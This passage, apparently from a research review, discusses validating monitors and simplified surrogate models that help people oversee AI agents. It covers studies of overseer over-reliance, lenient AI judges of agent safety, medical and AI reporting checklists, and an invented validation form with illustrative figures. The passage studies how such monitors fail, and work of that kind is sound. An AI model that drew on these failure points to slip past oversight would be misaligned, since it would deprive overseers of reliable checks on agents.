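| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting correct answers. They missed as many errors as before and were more confident about the ones they missed. The study is small, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Still, someone who saw only the accuracy figures would think the new display had made oversight slightly safer.

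In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) came closer to asking people to intervene. They built a simulated self-driving car that drove well except in the leftmost lane, where it always took the same action, such as accelerating. Each of 160 people watched five example drives, then chose from each pair of new scenes the one in which they would take the wheel. The researchers had scored sets of examples by how well a simple model trained on them predicted the car's other actions. People who saw a high-scoring set chose better than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

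This is encouraging because examples that made a better surrogate also made better overseers. But every participant saw a summary of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show that a good summary is better than no summary. Participants also had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, which makes it impossible to count needless interventions.

### Relying on the surrogate to the right degree

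An overseer can rely on a surrogate too much, by accepting its mistakes, or too little, by ignoring it when it is right. Doctors made something like the second error when they ordered scans despite a negative result from the Canadian CT Head Rule. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that both errors make a person and machine perform worse together, and that such pairs often do worse than one of the two alone.

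That paper also cites a way to measure reliance with two figures. The first is how often people switch to the machine's answer when they start out wrong and the machine is right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the machine is wrong. A single rate of agreement mixes the two, so it would not show that someone who always defers scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

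Most aids seem to help people more when the model is right than when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), they made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. The finding about inconsistencies is a problem for designers of simplified models, because most would aim for a smooth and consistent account of the agent.

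### A trial with overseers

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned overseers of language-model agents to work with or without a simplified model of the agents' behaviour and then counted the overseers' errors. Such a trial would be fairly cheap because it could use recordings of completed runs. An overseer would watch each recording up to some point and decide whether to stop the run, and the researchers would already know how the run ended.

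The trial should randomise overseers rather than runs, because overseers, like the doctors in Stiell's trials, can't unlearn a rule. Both groups need equal time to get to know the agent. A third group could see the surrogate's alarms but not its rules, as in the black-box condition of the apartment experiments. If that group did as well as the one that saw the rules, the benefit would come from the surrogate's predictions and not from being able to read it.

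The recordings must include runs on which the surrogate is wrong, in both directions. Suppose each overseer judges 40 runs, and the surrogate is right about 32 of them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Type of run | Runs | Stopped without the surrogate | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, surrogate raises an alarm | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Fails, no alarm | 4 | 2 | 0 |
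| Succeeds, surrogate raises an alarm | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Succeeds, no alarm | 20 | 3 | 1 |

The surrogate cuts the total number of missed failures from 8 to 5 and leaves needless interventions at 4. But only the separate rows show that overseers who had the surrogate caught none of the failures it missed, while those without it caught half of them. If the surrogate tends to miss the most damaging failures, overseers who have it are worse off, even though they miss fewer failures in total.

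Researchers should score time as a third measure and report it alongside the errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A surrogate that halves the time per run may do so only because people have stopped looking for errors.

The order of the runs matters too. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason to shuffle the runs separately for each overseer. For the same reason, a trial in which 40% of runs fail will probably make overseers more alert than they would be at work, where failures may be rare.

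The trial would have to be larger than most of the studies above. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of failures caught from 40% to 55%, it would need about 170 independent judgements in each group. But judgements by the same person are correlated, because some overseers are more careful than others. If that correlation is 0.1, a plausible guess, and each person judges 16 failing runs, the requirement is multiplied by 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5, to about 425 judgements, or 27 overseers, in each group. Measuring over-reliance takes more people, because each of them sees only four failures that the surrogate misses. Detecting a fall from 50% to 35% on those runs would take about 55 overseers per group.

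Recordings can't show whether stepping in would have led to a better result. That takes replay or a test in live use.

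## What a validation report must contain

Most overseers won't run these tests themselves. They will read the surrogate developer's account, and they can judge the evidence only if that account includes how the developer got it. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for years, because studies of prediction models often left out basic details and sometimes didn't describe the final model at all.

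### TRIPOD+AI and related tools

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current medical standard, a checklist for any study that develops or tests a prediction model, whether by regression or machine learning. It replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which dealt mainly with regression. The team drew up 65 candidate items and asked statisticians, doctors, machine-learning researchers, journal editors and others to rate them in two surveys, which received 170 and 200 replies. A meeting of 28 people then debated the 17 items that were new, reworded or disputed. The final checklist has 27 items with 52 parts.

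Several of these items would have helped readers in the cases described earlier.

| What authors must report | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose and users (item 3b) | Epic said the right sepsis threshold depends on whether a rapid-response team or ward staff will use it |
| Sources of data and how representative they are (5a) | Chen and colleagues tested their monitor on runs from the same benchmark as the training runs |
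| Outcome, and how and when somebody assessed it (8a) | Epic's developers counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis |
| Sample size and its justification (10) | Only 22 of Chen and colleagues' test runs succeeded, so the rate of false stops is very uncertain |
| Missing data, and reasons for leaving any out (11) | The C-Spine validation left out 845 patients, seven of whom had important injuries |
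| Performance measures, with confidence intervals (12e, 23a) | The kidney-injury models kept ranking patients well while their probabilities became too high |
| The full model, or how to get access to it (22) | Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model before outsiders published a thorough test |

Item 6c also matters for agents. It covers what treatment the patients received and how the researchers allowed for it. For an agent, the equivalent of treatment is any intervention by an overseer during the recorded runs.

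The checklist does not clearly require a study to report calibration. Item 12e asks authors to specify the measures they used and gives calibration only as an example, so a study that measured just the AUROC could arguably comply by saying so. An overseer who stops runs when the predicted probability reaches a fixed threshold should insist on a calibration measure.

Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. A developer could report every item for a useless surrogate, such as one that gives all runs the same risk, but readers could at least see the problem.

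*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. A reviewer uses the second set to rate the risk of bias, meaning the potential for a systematic error in the reported performance, and also rates whether the model suits the intended use. A TRIPOD+AI report on Chen and colleagues' monitor would show that all the runs came from one benchmark, and a PROBAST+AI reviewer would decide how much that matters. The reviewer can't do this if the report is incomplete. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept to the older version of PROBAST, partly because so many studies lacked the necessary details that the new version would mostly have measured poor reporting.

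DECIDE-AI covers the first use of an AI decision aid in real care, including its safety and how staff work with it. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centres, recommends DECIDE-AI for the move from silent mode to supervised use. For an agent, the equivalent point is when alarms first reach an overseer.

TRIPOD-LLM adapts the checklist to studies of large language models in health care, which Collins and colleagues had not considered when they developed TRIPOD+AI. Even when the agent is a language model, the choice of checklist depends on the surrogate, because the surrogate is the model under test. TRIPOD+AI is the better fit for a state machine or a list of seven rules. A surrogate that is itself a language model, such as Vasudev and colleagues' critic, would need items from both checklists.

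### Whether checklists improve reporting

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is weak. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) scored 70 articles from seven leading medical journals against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* applied the same checklist to ten years of studies. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Shashwat Singh, 2025) checked 522 abstracts about AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before and after TRIPOD+AI appeared.

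| Study | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues | Checklist items reported | 74% | 76% |
| Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues | Articles reporting calibration | 66% | 87% |
| Obstetric care | Checklist items reported | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Singh | Abstracts giving confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Singh | Abstracts giving numbers of both participants and outcomes | 32.7% | 39.9% |

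The rise in calibration is the only large change, and TRIPOD may not have caused it. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues found that overall reporting was no better in articles that cited the checklist, or in journals that require it, than in others. However, the later articles they studied appeared only one to two years after the checklist, which may have been too soon for it to have an effect. Singh's study may also have been too early, because many of the later studies it covered must have been under way or finished before TRIPOD+AI came out. Singh also scored all the abstracts alone and did not read the full papers.

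A completed checklist also doesn't guarantee complete reporting. Of the 140 studies in *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models*, six cited TRIPOD and one published a completed checklist. That one reported 52% of the required information, less than the median of 57% for all 140. Other reviews are more favourable. The five articles with a completed checklist in Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues' review reported 80% of the items. In *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models*, the three studies that claimed to follow TRIPOD scored 75%, compared with 56% for the others. These samples are tiny, and authors who attached a checklist were probably more careful to begin with.

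An organisation that runs agents has more power over developers than a journal has over authors, because it can keep a surrogate's alarms switched off until the report is complete and somebody outside the development team has checked it. The report also has to be short enough to use. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, breaks the checklist into 136 elements for scoring, which is reasonable for research on reporting but far too many for an overseer deciding whether to act on an alarm.

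### Reporting standards for AI evaluations and agents

Researchers have proposed many reporting standards for AI since 2025. For one of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on what AI companies should disclose when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under their checklist, companies should report the exact model version, the number of test items, measures of uncertainty, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Like TRIPOD+AI, the checklist concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the test.

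One detail missing from a report can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that the company had used an easier version of the test, with one correct answer per question. When the test's developers required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

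Reed and colleagues checked reports on three leading models against the STREAM criteria. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. One of those seven is that the company specify what evidence would show that its conclusions were wrong. A surrogate's developer should do the same before the validation, because almost any result can seem good enough afterwards.

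Reports on agents need more detail than reports on language models alone, since the result also depends on the prompts, the tools and the software around the model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for what was supposedly the same model on the same coding benchmark, but with different surrounding software. They scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each disclosed the benchmark version, the agent's set-up, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on ordinary language-model tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight identified its exact software environment with a reference that could not later be changed. One person did all the scoring, so another auditor might get somewhat different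 figures.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for agents that includes repeated trials, how often people intervened, and whether anyone outside the system verified the outcome. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds a monitoring plan and conditions for withdrawing the agent. *ACORN* (2026) is for scientists who used coding agents in their research. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes tests of agents.

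No published standard seems to cover behavioural surrogates or monitors. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) compares 15 earlier formats and tools, which deal with models, datasets, benchmarks and evaluations. A surrogate is a model, so a developer could write a model card for it. But an ordinary model card has no field for the agent whose behaviour the surrogate predicts, so an overseer could not tell from it when an update to the agent had made the card's results out of date.

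A report on a monitor also needs a field for how often the problem occurs in real use, because this affects what share of alerts are right. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a test of monitors that tell users about important decisions an agent has made. On each benchmark, 50 cases warranted an alert and 50 did not. On one benchmark, the better version of a monitor built on the GLM-5.3 model caught 80% of the cases that warranted an alert and raised false alarms on 16% of those that did not, so 40 of its 48 alerts were right. If only 2% of cases in real use warranted an alert, and the monitor caught cases and raised false alarms at the same rates, about 9% of its alerts would be right.

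The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a metric for surrogates, the Surrogacy Efficacy Score. It measures fidelity, or how closely a simple model, such as a decision tree, matches the predictions of the model it was trained to copy. The entry, which the OECD hasn't vetted, recommends the score for detecting unreliable models, overfitting and changes in the data, but fidelity alone can't detect these problems. An overseer can't tell from the 98% in the logging example which version of the agent the developer tested, where the runs came from or when the surrogate fails.

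### A one-page form for a surrogate

The form below is new, and no standards body has adopted it. It combines items from TRIPOD+AI, STREAM, and the audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi with fields based on the failures described in earlier sections. The entries describe an invented agent that matches invoices with deliveries and prepares payments. Before the company sends a payment, the agent's surrogate estimates the risk that the payment is wrong.

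| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent: exact version, prompts, tools and limits | Model version dated 12 May 2026; system prompt 12; tools to search invoices, look up deliveries and prepare payments; at most 40 steps |
| Surrogate: type, access, frozen version and date | Logistic regression with six inputs; weights and code open to the company's auditors; version 1.3, frozen on 14 August 2026 |
| Intended decision and user | A payments clerk decides whether to hold a payment; alarm at a predicted risk of 10% |
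| Source of tasks | Derivation: 9,000 live orders from June and July 2026. Validation: 5,130 live orders from September and October, with scores hidden from clerks |
| Split by task | The team assigned each supplier to one set by lot, so no order or supplier appears in both |
| Outcome label | The agent prepared a payment with the wrong amount or payee, or paid an invoice twice. Two clerks judged each payment after 30 days without seeing its score. They agreed on 97%, and a third clerk decided the rest |
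| Missing data | The team left out 130 validation orders (2.5%) that suppliers had cancelled |
| Runs and failures | Office supplies: 4,000 runs, 120 failures. Machine parts: 1,000 runs, 80 failures |
| Calibration in each setting | Office supplies: predicted 3.2%, observed 3.0%, slope 0.95. Machine parts: predicted 4.5%, observed 8.0%, slope 0.70 |
| Alarms, with 95% intervals | Office supplies: 240 alarms, 72 right; caught 60% of failures (51% to 68%). Machine parts: 50 alarms, 32 right; caught 40% (30% to 51%) |
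| Trivial baseline | Office supplies: holding the 240 largest payments would have caught 48 failures, against 72 for the surrogate |
| Repeated attempts at the same task | Not tested, so an alarm may mean only that the order is difficult |
| Results that would rule out use, set in advance | Catching less than half of failures, or fewer than one alarm in five being right |
| Decision | Office supplies: clerks may consult the alarm. Machine parts: no use. Neither: automatic holds, because there has been no impact analysis |
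| Expiry | 28 February 2027 |
| Triggers for earlier revalidation | A new model version, prompt, tool or type of purchase; or more than 25 or fewer than 5 failures in a monthly random sample of 500 office-supply payments (15 expected) |

The form leaves out the surrogate's fidelity on office supplies. That fidelity is 94.6% if every run without an alarm counts as a predicted success, but always predicting success would score 97%. The comparison with the largest payments is more useful because it uses the same amount of the clerks' time.

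Reporting each setting separately also changes the decision. Across both settings, the surrogate caught 104 of 200 failures, or 52%, which would have been enough to pass the first test. But in the machine-parts setting, it underestimates the risk and misses most of the failures. Recalibrating it might help, but the team would then have to test the new version on new orders. The machine-parts sample also has only 80 failures, below the minimum of 100 that Cowley and colleagues recommend for external validation.

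The outcome label describes the payment as the agent prepared it, before any clerk corrects it. A wrong payment still counts as the agent's failure if a clerk fixes it after an alarm. The corrections therefore don't make the surrogate seem to overpredict failures, as successful treatment can make a medical model seem to overpredict poor outcomes. This works only because the alarm comes after the agent has prepared the payment.

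The form also has a field for who or what assigned the labels, because many developers use a language model to judge agent runs. In joint tests described by UK AISI, such judges disagreed with people on whether agents' runs were safe about 23% of the time for one model and 28% for another. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the people. If a judge misses the same failures during both derivation and validation, the surrogate can appear well calibrated while underestimating the risk.

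The expiry date and triggers follow the advice in *Evaluation and Monitoring* to decide, before anyone starts using a tool, when to withdraw it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that checks for drift can miss subtle changes, so the form expires even if no trigger goes off. The three-month period is a judgement, and a company whose agent changes often might choose a shorter one.

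A form like this could go unused, as many others have. Reuel and colleagues blame the work of filling in forms by hand, which often repeats what other documents already contain. They found that 96.5% of the published AI results they analysed lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Software could fill in the versions, dates and numbers of runs from the agent's logs, and switch off the alarms when the version in the logs no longer matches the one on the form. The software would miss an update that the provider made without changing the version name.

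*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that reporting standards for agents should be machine-checkable and that outsiders should do the scoring. Software could check this form for suppliers that appear in both sets, but a person would have to check the outcome labels. An auditor who didn't help build the surrogate could relabel a random sample of payments, including some that raised no alarm.
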